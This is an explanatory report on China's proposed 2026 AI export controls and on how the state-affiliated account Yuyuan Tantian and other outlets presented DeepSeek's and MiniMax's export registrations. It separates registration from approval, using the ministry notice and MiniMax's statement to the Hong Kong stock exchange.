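# How Chinese state media presented the clearance of DeepSeek and MiniMax to release AI models abroad, October 2026

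## What rules had China proposed when the post appeared?

Late on 22 October 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, reported that two leading AI developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed a new export registration, along with open-source release and licensing for use abroad. Its explainer on the messaging app WeChat, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) (roughly, "What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"), also said that the great majority of Chinese AI technology would stay free to export. The business news outlet Yicai relayed the news at 23:57 that night in a flash, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

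The rules behind the registration were then six days old, and the larger part of them was still only a proposal.

### The catalogue

China lists the technologies whose export it controls in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the catalogue). The commerce and science ministries maintain it under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, which directs the government's trade authority to draw up, adjust and publish such a list with other departments. The ministries have revised it several times since 2001, both adding and removing entries, according to CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A with the commerce ministry's spokesperson.

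The catalogue has two classes: prohibited technologies, which may not leave the country, and restricted technologies, which may leave only if the exporter first obtains a licence. Most technologies are in neither class and need no licence under the catalogue.

In an earlier revision, in August 2020, the ministries added recommendation algorithms that use data analysis to push personalised content to users to the catalogue's restricted class. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, was then negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business under pressure from the first Trump administration, and the algorithm was a large part of what a buyer would be paying for. The new entry named neither TikTok nor the United States, but it meant that ByteDance needed a licence from Beijing to hand the algorithm over. Foreign readers therefore had some reason to reserve judgment when the spokesperson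 described the 2026 revision as routine work aimed at no particular country.

### Announcement No. 48

The two ministries published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. The state news agency Xinhua reproduced the text in *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The announcement contains a draft that is not yet binding and a duty that applied from the same day.

The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar manufacturing and five in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists a few of them: software that writes and mutates malicious code, AI-assisted discovery of security flaws, the core techniques of large language models, and the design of AI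 chips.

The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. Both totals cover all three fields, and some of the 14 are unrelated to computing, such as ways of genetically modifying pathogens and the production of a newer type of solar module. In AI, the ministry gave malicious-code generation as an example of a technology it would prohibit, and AI-assisted discovery of flaws as one it would restrict.

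Anyone could send comments by email, fax or post until 15 November on the choice of technologies, the technical criteria, the controls and the exemptions, all of which could still change. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in the earlier discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that the criteria for some AI entries had changed repeatedly since a first draft several months earlier, as the industry changed. They also said the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Their account, given to a state-affiliated outlet, is consistent with the ministry's statement that it had consulted the main firms.

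The registration duty is much shorter and applied immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must file details with the commerce ministry before it exports any technology listed in the draft. The duty covers the transfer of ownership to a foreign party, the licensing of Chinese technology for use abroad, and any change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands. It also covers exports begun but not finished by 16 October. The ministry cites Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the basis.

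On 22 October, the draft's bans and licence requirements did not yet apply to AI companies, but the filing duty attached to the same list did. DeepSeek and MiniMax could therefore have completed a registration by that date, but they could not have obtained a licence under the new entries, which were not yet law.

### What it means to export a model

In solar power, a method of making cells is technology and a finished panel is a product. The draft does not restrict finished panels. AI models are harder to classify because a single set of files can be both the product and the technology.

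Those files hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without using the developer's own service and can adapt it to new uses, according to a brief on Chinese models by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

China Daily (2026) reported that the AI startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude, the model of the American developer Anthropic, to DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026, and that Lindy's chief executive said the switch saved millions of dollars. A company like Lindy could use the Chinese model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Lindy's software would send a customer's request over the internet to DeepSeek's machines and get an answer back. DeepSeek would keep the model's weights and could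 raise the price, alter the model or end Lindy's access.

In an open release, DeepSeek publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, which Chinese sources usually call open source. Lindy could copy the weights onto rented servers in Virginia and run the model there without contacting DeepSeek again. Lindy's copy would keep working even if DeepSeek later withdrew the model or Beijing made it do so.

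Running a model's weights on servers outside China is local deployment abroad, even if the weights are not openly released. DeepSeek could, for example, give the weights of an unpublished model to one foreign customer under contract, or install them in its own overseas data centre.

The commerce ministry's test in all these cases is whether restricted technology leaves China. API access falls outside the proposed controls because a person in Brazil who types questions into a Chinese chatbot is only using a service. Local deployment abroad does meet the test, so the dispute over "closing the door" is mostly about who may hold the weights. Open release would qualify for an automatic licence, a simplified permit meant to let an export go ahead almost as soon as the company files. Weights that are already public would stay outside the controls.

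### DeepSeek and MiniMax

The two companies named on 22 October live off the foreign market in rather different ways.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became known around the world in early 2025 with its model R1, and it built its reputation on giving away its models' weights. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro model at 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. For most of its life the company had no outside investors, and around the turn of 2026 The Information described it as wholly funded by its parent, a hedge fund. That seems to have changed in the week of the announcement. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) noted reports that DeepSeek had raised $15 billion from the internet group Tencent and the battery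 maker CATL.

MiniMax, from Shanghai, is a much smaller business that publishes its accounts because its shares trade in Hong Kong. Fortune (2026) reported that its 2025 revenue rose 159 percent to $79 million, and that 70 percent of this, or roughly $55 million, came from outside China. MiniMax was also preparing to sell shares on the mainland, and at the end of May it signed the agreement that opens the listing process, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). If China actually stopped it from releasing models abroad, most of its sales would be at risk.

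### The reports of summer 2026

People had been discussing such a closing for more than three months when Yuyuan Tantian addressed it. The discussion came amid several measures to stop foreign buyers from acquiring Chinese AI companies and technology. In April the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. About a month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules on cross-border deals that took effect on 1 July. The Nation, a Thai newspaper, reported that these rules require official approval for exports of restricted technology and let the authorities reverse a foreign transaction after it has been completed.

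In early July, Reuters reported that officials had met large technology firms over the past month to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' version of the report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), cites three unnamed people. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and the planning agency attended, as did companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

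Two of the three people said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Only one said officials had discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and only that person mentioned limits on who may fund AI startups. Two said the scope was unsettled and any limits might apply only to future models. Reuters could not learn how restrictions would work or whether they would ever take effect.

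Reuters cited a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, summarized in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, as a hint of what the rules might look like. The participants proposed regulating open-source AI in tiers. Basic tools would require a simple filing, more advanced technology would require a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would either not be released publicly or be restricted to use inside China. The proposal came from scholars and did not commit the government to anything, but it showed that people close to the courts were discussing a ban on some open releases.

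On 21 July the Financial Times, citing two people involved in the discussions, reported that the commerce ministry had asked AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, about limits on sending key training data abroad and on letting foreign users download model weights. The ministry had also sought views on stopping overseas chipmakers such as TSMC from producing advanced chips to Chinese designs. According to the report, the measures could go into the next revision of the catalogue, but regulators were still considering the industry's responses. Reuters, which summarised the report in The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*, said it could not immediately verify it.

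*What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, from Gradient Flow's newsletter for people who build AI products, concluded that officials had decided nothing and that Chinese open models were not about to disappear. But it advised builders to stop assuming that every future release from Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek would arrive promptly, worldwide and with downloadable weights, and to have a second supplier ready. It expected the first real signal to come from how the big Chinese labs released their next models.

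The summer's reports match the October draft on the main points. The commerce ministry was in charge, it worked through the catalogue, and the proposed entries included large models, training data and chip design. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the authorities had begun work on the draft in the first half of the year and had brought in leading companies to assess it, which agrees with the timing Reuters gave. The match is weaker on downloads of weights, where the Financial Times had described possible limits but the draft offers an automatic licence for open release. The public record does not show whether the ministry softened its position after hearing from the companies, as the two lawyers' account would suggest, or whether the limit was only ever one option among several.

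### "Closing the door"

Someone who had followed the news since July could easily have taken the announcement of 16 October as confirmation that Beijing was tightening control of AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story from the next day, recalled the July talks and called the proposals Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security. But the story also reported that the proposals excluded API access and that the ministry had given assurances that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, so a narrower reading was also possible from the start.

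The word "ban" also appeared inside China. On 21 October, a day before Yuyuan Tantian's article, the mainland magazine South Wind Window published Rong Zhihui's (2026) *跑不了了,中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (roughly, "No getting away now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). The text was calmer than the headline. Rong explained that ordinary users abroad and developers who call Chinese models through an API would notice no difference, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights had long been public, would escape any real restriction. According to Rong, the transactions at risk were transfers of ownership, licences for foreign use, foreign takeovers, and the local deployment abroad of unpublished restricted models. Even so, Rong called the announcement the start of a new phase in Chinese AI governance that puts "technological sovereignty" first.

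Yuyuan Tantian opened its 22 October article by asking whether China was about to shut the door on exports of AI technology. It said the question had been circulating for two days in the markets and in policy research circles outside China, and traced it to the announcement of 16 October. This narrow explanation of the worry omits the July reports of possible limits on foreign downloads, which came three months before the draft appeared, and the mainland press, where a national magazine had just put "AI ban" in a headline.

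The commerce ministry had already answered in general terms on 16 October, with a list of exemptions. Nobody outside the government had yet seen a named company go through the new procedure and be allowed to publish and license its models abroad.

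## Who published the post, and what did it say?

Yuyuan Tantian named two companies in an article published shortly before midnight on Thursday 22 October 2026. The earliest time stamp, 23:49 Beijing time, is on a copy that the financial news site Wallstreetcn ran under Yuyuan Tantian's byline with a link to WeChat. The original was therefore online by then, and perhaps a little earlier.

### From Thursday night to Sunday

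Yicai published a news flash eight minutes later. The news site Jiemian followed at 00:22 on Friday with the same headline, which translates as "DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed open-source release and overseas licensing". Yicai based its item on the article's opening paragraphs, with one small change. Where Yuyuan Tantian had "learned" of the registrations, Yicai wrote *据悉*, a stock phrase in Chinese news that means roughly "it is understood". The flash credits Yuyuan Tantian at the top, but a hurried reader could think that several newsrooms had heard the same thing. The Hong Kong Economic Journal attributed the claim more carefully in *AI丨DeepSeek及MiniMax完成開源和海外授權使用*, repeating the account's name right beside it.

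On Friday 23 October Yuyuan Tantian published a second post, about internet users abroad who wanted other Chinese developers of open models to do the same. It was online by 16:40, when AsiaOne published a Reuters story describing both posts, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). Reuters dated the first post to Thursday and the second to Friday. It wrote that the companies had won "state approval", a stronger phrase than Yuyuan Tantian had used, and that neither company had replied to its questions. Hafsa Naeem Baig distinguished the two posts in the same way in *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment* (2026), which Pakistan's The News International published at 19:37 Beijing time.

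The first confirmation from anyone other than the account came at 22:39 that evening, almost 23 hours after the article was published. Yicai reported, in *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), that MiniMax had told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered some of its recent and forthcoming models.

Some coverage is dated Saturday 24 October, which is probably how that date became attached to the announcement. The Thai outlet Posttoday published *จีนไฟเขียว "DeepSeek-MiniMax" ส่งออกโมเดล AI ลุยตลาดโลก* (2026) at 07:12 on Saturday, but it had last edited the text on Friday afternoon, and the article dates the post to Thursday 22 October. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews on Saturday, gives the same date for the announcement. On Sunday, Stan also dated it to "late on Thursday".

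One Chinese report gives a different date. Tian Ye and Huang Xinyi's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a Cailian Press report datelined 24 October and carried by the portal ifeng a day later, dates the disclosure to 23 October. It also attributes the appeal from overseas users to the same post as the registrations, although Reuters found the appeal in a separate post on Friday. The reporters seem to have merged the two posts and kept the later date. Time zones could move the first post to 23 October, since it was already past midnight in Tokyo when it appeared, but not to the 24th. No coverage from that weekend describes a new post on Saturday. The first post therefore dates from 22 October and the follow-up from 23 October.

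### The article, in its own order

The article has a short opening and four numbered parts, each under a question.

The writers opened with the rumour that China was closing its door, then attributed two questions to unnamed people: why would a country that stresses openness in technology suddenly limit AI exports, and did the draft mark a change of policy? They answered with one sentence on the news about DeepSeek and MiniMax. The rest of the article is about the rules and does not mention either company.

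That sentence opens with *谭主了解到*, roughly "Tan has learned". Tan is the account's narrator. The writers named no official and cited no document, so readers had only the account's word for the most newsworthy claim in the article. The writers also didn't say which models the companies had registered, and they gave no date beyond saying that six days had passed since the announcement.

The next part of the article is better sourced. For the history of the draft, it cites the Dacheng lawyers Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, whom a reader could in principle contact. Most of what it attributes to them is reassuring. But it also reports that companies now cared more about whether clearer operating instructions would follow, which means that even the firms Beijing had consulted did not yet know how some of this would work in practice. The article then says that the commerce ministry's question-and-answer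 text explained what the ministry would leave alone at greater length, and more concretely, than what it would control. Anyone can check that against the published text. The article takes this as proof that the catalogue is mainly about drawing a boundary. That is a generous inference, because a ministry trying to calm companies would write the same way whether its controls were narrow or broad.

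**What the rules cover.** The longest part starts from the difference between exporting a technology and exporting a product, which the writers expected non-specialists to miss. Besides API access, they placed websites, apps, software rented over the internet and light versions on a customer's own device outside the controls. They then went through what the draft does aim at:

- **Data.** The ministries would prohibit the export of a model trained on China's "core data" and restrict one trained on "important data", the two most sensitive classes in Chinese data law. The size of the model makes no difference.
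- **Use.** An agent above a set level of performance would need a licence. If its developer built the technology specially or mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, the ministries would prohibit its export altogether.
- **Computing power.** The draft would add the design of AI chips and the high-speed links that join chips or machines in a large cluster.

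The post then said that the great majority of AI technology would stay free to export once the measures had formally come into force, a condition that the short news items dropped. Under the planned easings, the automatic licence would cover open release, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, chips that they have made in foreign factories, joint research that draws on resources outside China, and work on international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, would get further help with the technology exports needed for training, sharing technology and writing rules together.

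Almost all of this restates the draft or the ministry's answers, though the writers seldom said which. The exception is Liu Hongmei's forecast that the new rules would not disrupt companies' existing plans abroad. Whether a licence requirement disrupts those plans depends on how fast officials issue licences and how often they refuse them, and on 22 October there was no experience of either under the new entries.

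Under the heading "Why now", the writers mostly drew a contrast with American export policy, then repeated the ministry's description of the revision as routine. They used the phrase "Tan has learned" again, this time for the principle that officials mean to manage the act of exporting and not the technology itself. None of this explains the timing, because a routine revision could have come in 2025 or 2027. The writers also did not mention China's recent moves against foreign takeovers of its AI companies.

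**Why China can regulate this way.** The post argued, in reasoning that was nearly all the account's own, that export rules can rest on objective and measurable criteria only if someone can check a model's risks independently. It said the United States assumes that powerful AI is safe only in a few hands. It responded that training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, a figure it credited to unnamed "industry estimates", but that testing the finished model for dangers takes far fewer, so research institutes and government departments can do the testing themselves. It added that open weights let researchers and small teams anywhere study a model and build safety tools for it at low cost. According to the post, regulators who can measure risk can write precise rules. It gave examples of the thresholds in the draft: more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic)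 in training, more than two trillion parameters, or capability among the ten best in the world.

The thresholds, which are the last step of the argument, do not follow from its premises. The premises are about testing a model for danger, but a company can count a model's parameters or add up the computing that went into it without a safety test. A ranking among the world's top ten does require tests, but of ability, not harm. The thresholds may be sensible as rough stand-ins for risk, and they do spare companies some guesswork, as the writers also claimed.

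The account said in the same passage that the purpose of the registration requirement is to let the authorities know in advance which exports companies want to make. By that description, DeepSeek and MiniMax had told the ministry of their plans.

In the final part, on the purpose of the system, the writers said that China used to be mostly on the defensive against foreign technology blockades, but now leads in more and more fields and has to decide how to manage what it owns. This comes closer to answering "why now" than the part under that heading. They described the goal as a national capability to manage technology trade with precision. Regulators would find and stop individual transfers that endanger national security, including leaks of sensitive technology disguised as business cooperation. China would also begin to shape international rules instead of merely accepting them. The writers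 called the catalogue one small step in filling a gap, and ended by saying that security and openness can coexist within one system.

The article opens by reassuring readers about restrictions on releasing AI models abroad, but ends by describing a tool for imposing them selectively. Yicai's news flash and Reuters' short report the next day both leave out the ending. Most people abroad who heard the news therefore didn't hear about the tool, the part that would have interested a foreign trade official most.

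### An account in the state broadcaster's family

CCTV belongs to China Media Group, the party-controlled organisation that runs China's national television and radio. In March 2019, during the first trade war between China and the United States, an account called Yuyuan Tantian was registered on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, and began publishing articles, although its founding is usually dated to 6 April. The writer used a personal name and claimed to be "a female PhD in economics". That August, Sun Yusheng, a deputy director of China Media Group, confirmed that the broadcaster had created the account. Sun called it a "self-media" brand, a term Chinese speakers normally use for independent bloggers.

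The account is named after Yuyuantan, a park opposite CCTV's headquarters in Beijing. The writers replaced one character of the park's name with another that sounds the same, and the *tantian* in the account's name is a homophone of the word for chatting. The narrator is *Tan zhu*, roughly "Master Tan", who promises in the 22 October article to explain the rules to everyone and says at one point that the answer is very clearly no. The headline follows a pattern the account has used before. Nine days earlier, it used the same words, "what is going on with", in the headline of an article on the supposed halving of China's hybrid car exports in talks with the European Union. Each headline repeats a rumour or a slogan, and the article offers to explain what is really happening.

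The chatty style is meant to steer public opinion, and the people in charge have said so openly. In 2023 Qian Wei, who directs the group's centre for news and new media, called such accounts "light cavalry capable of fighting tough battles" over public opinion and counted them among the group's tools for "public opinion guidance", the official term for steering what people think.

Announcement No. 48, by contrast, is a ministry notice with a legal basis, a deadline for comments and the names of the two ministries responsible for it. Xinhua relayed its wording. A company that wants to know whether it must register has to read the notice, and it can hold the ministries to what they wrote there, but not to a WeChat article by a narrator called Master Tan. That leaves the account's writers free to name two companies, let lawyers describe how a draft changed, and argue with Washington, none of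 which a notice can do.

According to Luqiu Luwei, who teaches journalism at Hong Kong Baptist University, such "small accounts", as they are known in China, are also useful because they have more freedom than official ones and because official media and the government can quickly disown anything they publish that proves inaccurate. If the report about DeepSeek and MiniMax had been inaccurate, the commerce ministry would not have had to retract anything.

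Other official outlets treat the account as one of their own. On 28 July 2026 Hualong, Chongqing's official news portal, carried a Yuyuan Tantian piece on open models under a headline about breaking Western prejudice. This was a week after the Financial Times report on possible limits to foreign downloads. If the report was right, the account was publicly praising open release while officials privately discussed how far to restrict it. The account's October message on open models continued a position it had taken before the draft appeared.

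### How good are its signals?

Two episodes from 2025 allow a check, because in both the account published first and the government's position became clear soon afterwards.

By the end of April 2025, American tariffs on many Chinese goods were 145 percent, and China had retaliated with tariffs of 125 percent. President Trump had said in an interview that his administration was talking with China. On 30 April, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun denied knowing of any consultations or negotiations on tariffs. The next day, according to Reuters, Yuyuan Tantian wrote on Weibo that the United States had "proactively reached out to China through multiple channels", citing anonymous sources. The post also described Washington as "the more anxious party", according to Dhaka Tribune's *US reaches out to China for tariff talks*.

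Within about a day, on Friday morning Beijing time, Bloomberg published *China hints at possible thaw with U.S. in evaluating trade talks* (2025), which offered some confirmation of the post. Less than two weeks after the post, China and the United States had met in Geneva and reached a result. Wang Jiangyu, a professor in Hong Kong, called it a major bargaining result, according to City University of Hong Kong's *U.S.-China tariff talks, phased reconciliation and G2 debate* (2025).

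Readers who took the post as a sign that Beijing was ready to talk were right. The post did not contradict Guo, since an approach is not yet a negotiation. But its claim about who had approached whom rested on anonymous sources and helped Beijing bargain, because the side that asks for talks looks like the side that needs them.

The American chipmaker Nvidia made the H20 less powerful than its best AI chips so that it could sell it to Chinese customers under American export rules. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over the risk that the chips could be tracked or turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian said on WeChat that the chip was a security concern and was neither advanced nor good for the environment. The post concluded that "as consumers, we certainly have the option not to buy it", as translated in Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe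 for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). On 12 August Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins and Ian King reported that China was urging firms to avoid the H20, according to their headline in a list of technology news kept by Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

The account broke less news in this case, because the regulator had already moved in public. The article prepared readers for the next step by presenting an official preference as a customer's free choice, and buyers at Chinese technology companies had good reason to take the hint. The sequence shows only that the account's writers knew, or guessed well, where policy was heading, and is not evidence that the chip had a back door.

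Two cases make a short record, and people remember both because something followed. Measuring how often the account is right would also require counting the posts after which nothing happened. Still, people who follow the account professionally take it seriously. The Star's *US reached out to Beijing to initiate tariff talks* (2025) described it as an account that regularly signals Beijing's views on trade. investingLive's *US recently reached out to China for tariff talks* (2025), written for traders, noted that the account generally reflects views the state has sanctioned. It said the post might be a legitimate sign of real talks, though hardly of a looming breakthrough. KSL's *US wants to start tariff talks with China, state media says*, another Reuters report, also hedged, saying the post was "potentially signaling" an openness to negotiate.

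People who watch Chinese state media often look for hidden political messages in this way, and not only in WeChat articles. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese-language media, describes how CCTV's film channel set off a trending topic on Weibo by scheduling *New York, I Love You* for an evening showing. Users remembered that in 2019, at a tense point in the trade dispute, the same channel had shown a 1956 film about Chinese soldiers fighting Americans in Korea. According to the newsletter, it is well documented that the channel chooses films to send political signals.

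By that standard, the sentence about DeepSeek and MiniMax was an unusually direct signal, on the kind of subject the account has been good at. The commerce ministry has a record of whether the two companies completed their registration, and someone with access to officials could easily learn this. Inventing the claim would also have been foolish, because MiniMax has shareholders in Hong Kong and would probably have had to correct a false report about its business within a day or so. Instead, the company told the exchange that the registration was complete, which confirms the claim for MiniMax but not for DeepSeek.

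This record gives weaker support to the promise that most AI technology will stay free to export. In 2025 the account matched or preceded decisions that Chinese officials announced or passed on within days, but the catalogue was at least weeks from being final. A well-connected writer could report in October what officials intended at the time, but officials could still change their plans.

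## Did DeepSeek and MiniMax receive approval or complete a registration?

MiniMax said it had completed a registration, and the only evidence about DeepSeek, a sentence from Yuyuan Tantian on 22 October 2026, also describes a registration. Neither MiniMax nor Yuyuan Tantian used a Chinese word for approval, though most of the English coverage referred to approval. Officials decide whether to grant an approval, while a registration is something a company does, so the two versions differ considerably on what the commerce ministry had done by that Thursday night.

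### The Chinese sentence and its English versions

Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the companies had 顺利履行登记手续, roughly "smoothly carried out the registration formalities". *Lüxing* is the verb used for performing a contract or a duty, and *dengji* is registration, as of a marriage or a house. For an approval, one would expect *pizhun* (approve) or *xuke* (permission, licence). The article distinguishes the two, since it uses *xuke* later, where the lawyer Liu Hongmei explains that companies will be able to apply to export restricted technology and "try to obtain" a licence once the new rules take effect.

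The rest of the sentence, 并完成开源和海外授权使用 ("and completed open release and licensed use overseas"), is harder to translate because *shouquan* can mean to authorise or to license, and the sentence doesn't specify who is authorising whom. In Announcement No. 48, the ministries use almost the same phrase for a Chinese owner who licenses technology to someone abroad. If it means the same here, DeepSeek and MiniMax are the ones giving permission, to their foreign users.

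| Where | Wording | What a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Yuyuan Tantian, 22 October | carried out the registration formalities, completed open release and overseas licensing | The companies filed, then released and licensed their models |
| MiniMax's filing, in Yicai, 23 October | completed the registration needed for open release and overseas licensing | The company filed and can go ahead |
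| Reuters, in AsiaOne, 23 October | "won state approval for global use" | Officials examined the models and agreed |
| The News International, 23 October | "completed registration procedures and secured approval" | The companies filed, and officials then agreed |
| ChinaTechNews, 24 October | "completed the registration process", later "new approval for global use" | Registration and approval are the same thing |
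| Stan, 25 October | "cleared" in the headline, "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" in the text | The state gave the companies a right they had lacked |

Under the announcement, a developer must register before it exports a listed technology, but it does not have to wait for anyone's consent. Readers of "won state approval" would reasonably assume that the ministry examined the models first, that it could have refused, and that developers without the same approval may not release their models abroad. The announcement supports only a weaker form of the third assumption and does not support the other two.

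The phrase "global use" is also misleading because, as ChinaTechNews pointed out, people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. App and API access does not count as an export, so the registration concerned the weights and their licences.

The phrase about licensing rights, which Stan presented as a quotation from the post, makes the company granting the license sound like the one receiving permission. "Cleared" is easier to defend because it can mean completing the required paperwork, as when a ship clears customs, and a company that had registered had met the one new condition then in force. But most readers will probably take "cleared" to mean "approved", especially in a headline about export controls.

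### How a company registers

The duty falls on the Chinese company exporting the technology, not on the foreign recipient. The exporter first compares its technology with the draft that the ministries attached to the announcement. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in the CCTV News Q&A of 16 October that exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology falls within the registration's scope. A company that has difficulty can consult the two ministries.

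Companies must still judge for themselves whether a model is covered, though they now have a list to guide them. A startup founder who sells to businesses abroad told Tian and Huang that, before the draft appeared, smaller firms had to guess where the limits lay, so many avoided foreign business to reduce their risk. Filing a form seems easy compared with the trouble a missed registration could cause, so a cautious company will tend to register models that may not be covered.

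The exporter then looks at the transaction. The version of the announcement on the commerce ministry's website, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists four cases: transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, foreign takeovers, and any other export for which the commerce ministry expressly requires registration, by a notice or similar means. The fourth case lets the ministry widen the duty to register without redrafting the announcement. Open release seems to fit the licensing case best, because a developer that publishes weights under the MIT licence, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, gives everyone permission to use them, including people abroad. The ministries do not state this explicitly, but MiniMax evidently read the rule in a similar way, because it registered for open release as well as for overseas licensing.

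If both the technology and the transaction are covered, the company registers in the ministry's online system for technology trade before the export takes place. According to the ministry's text, the main details are:

- who the exporter and the recipient are
- the country or region of destination
- the technology and what it is for
- the expected value of the export

A company that sends several technologies to one recipient at once may put them on one form. Otherwise it should, in principle, file separately.

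The registration requirement also covers exports already under way. Suppose a developer signed a contract in September to install an unpublished model on a customer's servers in Singapore, and was due to deliver the weights in November. Although the developer signed before the announcement, it has to register if the model contains a listed technology, because the delivery comes afterward.

### Could the ministry have refused?

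The published procedure ends when the company has registered. Neither the ministries nor the spokesperson mention a review, waiting period, certificate or grounds for refusal. *Pizhun*, the ordinary word for approve, appears once in the text that Xinhua reproduced, where the ministries note that they themselves had approval to open the consultation and start the registration. The announcement leaves the exact requirements to the online system and an annexed form, so officials may well query an entry or ask for more details, but that would not amount to a power to refuse the export.

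The ministry uses different language when it means a licence. In the same Q&A, the spokesperson said that exporters of controlled solar technology should apply for an export licence, which the ministry decides whether to grant, and then present it when handling foreign exchange, banking, tax and customs matters.

China's general regulations on technology trade, which the ministries cite as a basis for the announcement, make a similar distinction. As amended in 2020, they require an exporter of restricted technology to apply to the commerce ministry, which has 30 working days to approve or refuse. For technology that is neither prohibited nor restricted, the parties only register their contract, which is valid even if they don't. The interim registration for AI is stricter than ordinary contract registration because the company must file before it exports. Still, Chinese trade law already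 uses the word *dengji* for exports that need no permission.

The timing also fits a filing. The ministries published the announcement at about 4 p.m. on a Friday, and Yuyuan Tantian reported the registrations late the following Thursday. That left four full working days for two companies to register and, if the account's wording is right, to release and license models. Officials could hardly have examined several large models from scratch in that time. But they had been consulting leading companies for months and may already have known these models, so the speed does not rule out an informal check.

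The registration may have been more than paperwork. The ministry's spokesperson said it was meant to learn what companies want to export, manage exports more scientifically and guard against potential export risks. Yuyuan Tantian repeated the first two purposes but omitted the third. To guard against risks, the ministry presumably intends to act if a filing raises concerns, though the spokesperson did not explain how. The announcement also came from the ministry's security and control bureau, which would not collect forms merely for statistics.

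Chinese companies have also dealt with filings that work like approvals. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public in China, it has to file the model with the internet regulator. The regulator has the model tested and can hold up the filing until it is satisfied. This procedure is called *bei'an*, and the regulator uses *dengji* for a lighter one that covers apps that only call a model another company has already filed. The wording again points to the lighter kind of procedure, but a developer that has been through the heavier one would probably sound out officials before publishing weights that can't be withdrawn.

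Reuters' phrase "state approval" may therefore be a fair guess at the government's attitude, since the ministry knew about the exports and an account affiliated with the state broadcaster then reported them as good news. But it is wrong as a description of the procedure, or at least goes further than the published rules support. If the government later changed its mind, a company with an approval could point to it, whereas a company that had only registered could show just that it had told the ministry its plans.

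### What MiniMax told the stock exchange

MiniMax's statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange on the evening of 23 October is the best evidence about either company. 南财智讯's *MINIMAX-W：完成若干模型开源及海外授权使用所需的技术出口登记手续* (2026), a financial news flash, describes it as a voluntary announcement, meaning the listing rules did not require it. The Securities Times (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares had risen more than 16 percent that day, and this rise gave the company some reason to put on record what the registration covered.

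Yicai reported that MiniMax said it had followed the requirements of Announcement No. 48 and smoothly completed the commerce ministry's technology export registration. The company said it needed this registration for the open release and overseas licensing of certain models "recently released and expected to be released". It did not mention an approval, a licence or a review.

MiniMax's statement confirms Yuyuan Tantian's report but corrects it slightly. The account had written that the companies completed open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax wrote only that it had completed the registration those steps require, and it still expected to release the models. Yicai's news flash the night before was less accurate. Its headline omitted the registration and said both companies had completed the release and the licensing.

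The phrase "certain models" also means that MiniMax did not claim to have registered all its models. It did not name the registered models or say how many there were. Tian and Huang, reporting a day later, described the registration's scope in almost the same words and did not name the models either.

It is a little odd that the registration covers models already released. The ministries' text leaves out technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers, so weights that MiniMax had published before 16 October should not have needed registering. There are several possible explanations:

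- "Released" may mean that customers could use a model through MiniMax's own service while the company still held the weights.
- MiniMax may have published some weights in the week after the announcement.
- It may license foreign customers to use something that the public version lacks, such as a specially adapted model.
- It may simply have been careful. A company that earns most of its money abroad would have little reason to test how the ministry reads its own exemption.

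It is unclear from the statement which of these is right. Users abroad would want to know, because the first would mean that MiniMax was preparing to publish weights it had so far kept private.

### What is known about DeepSeek

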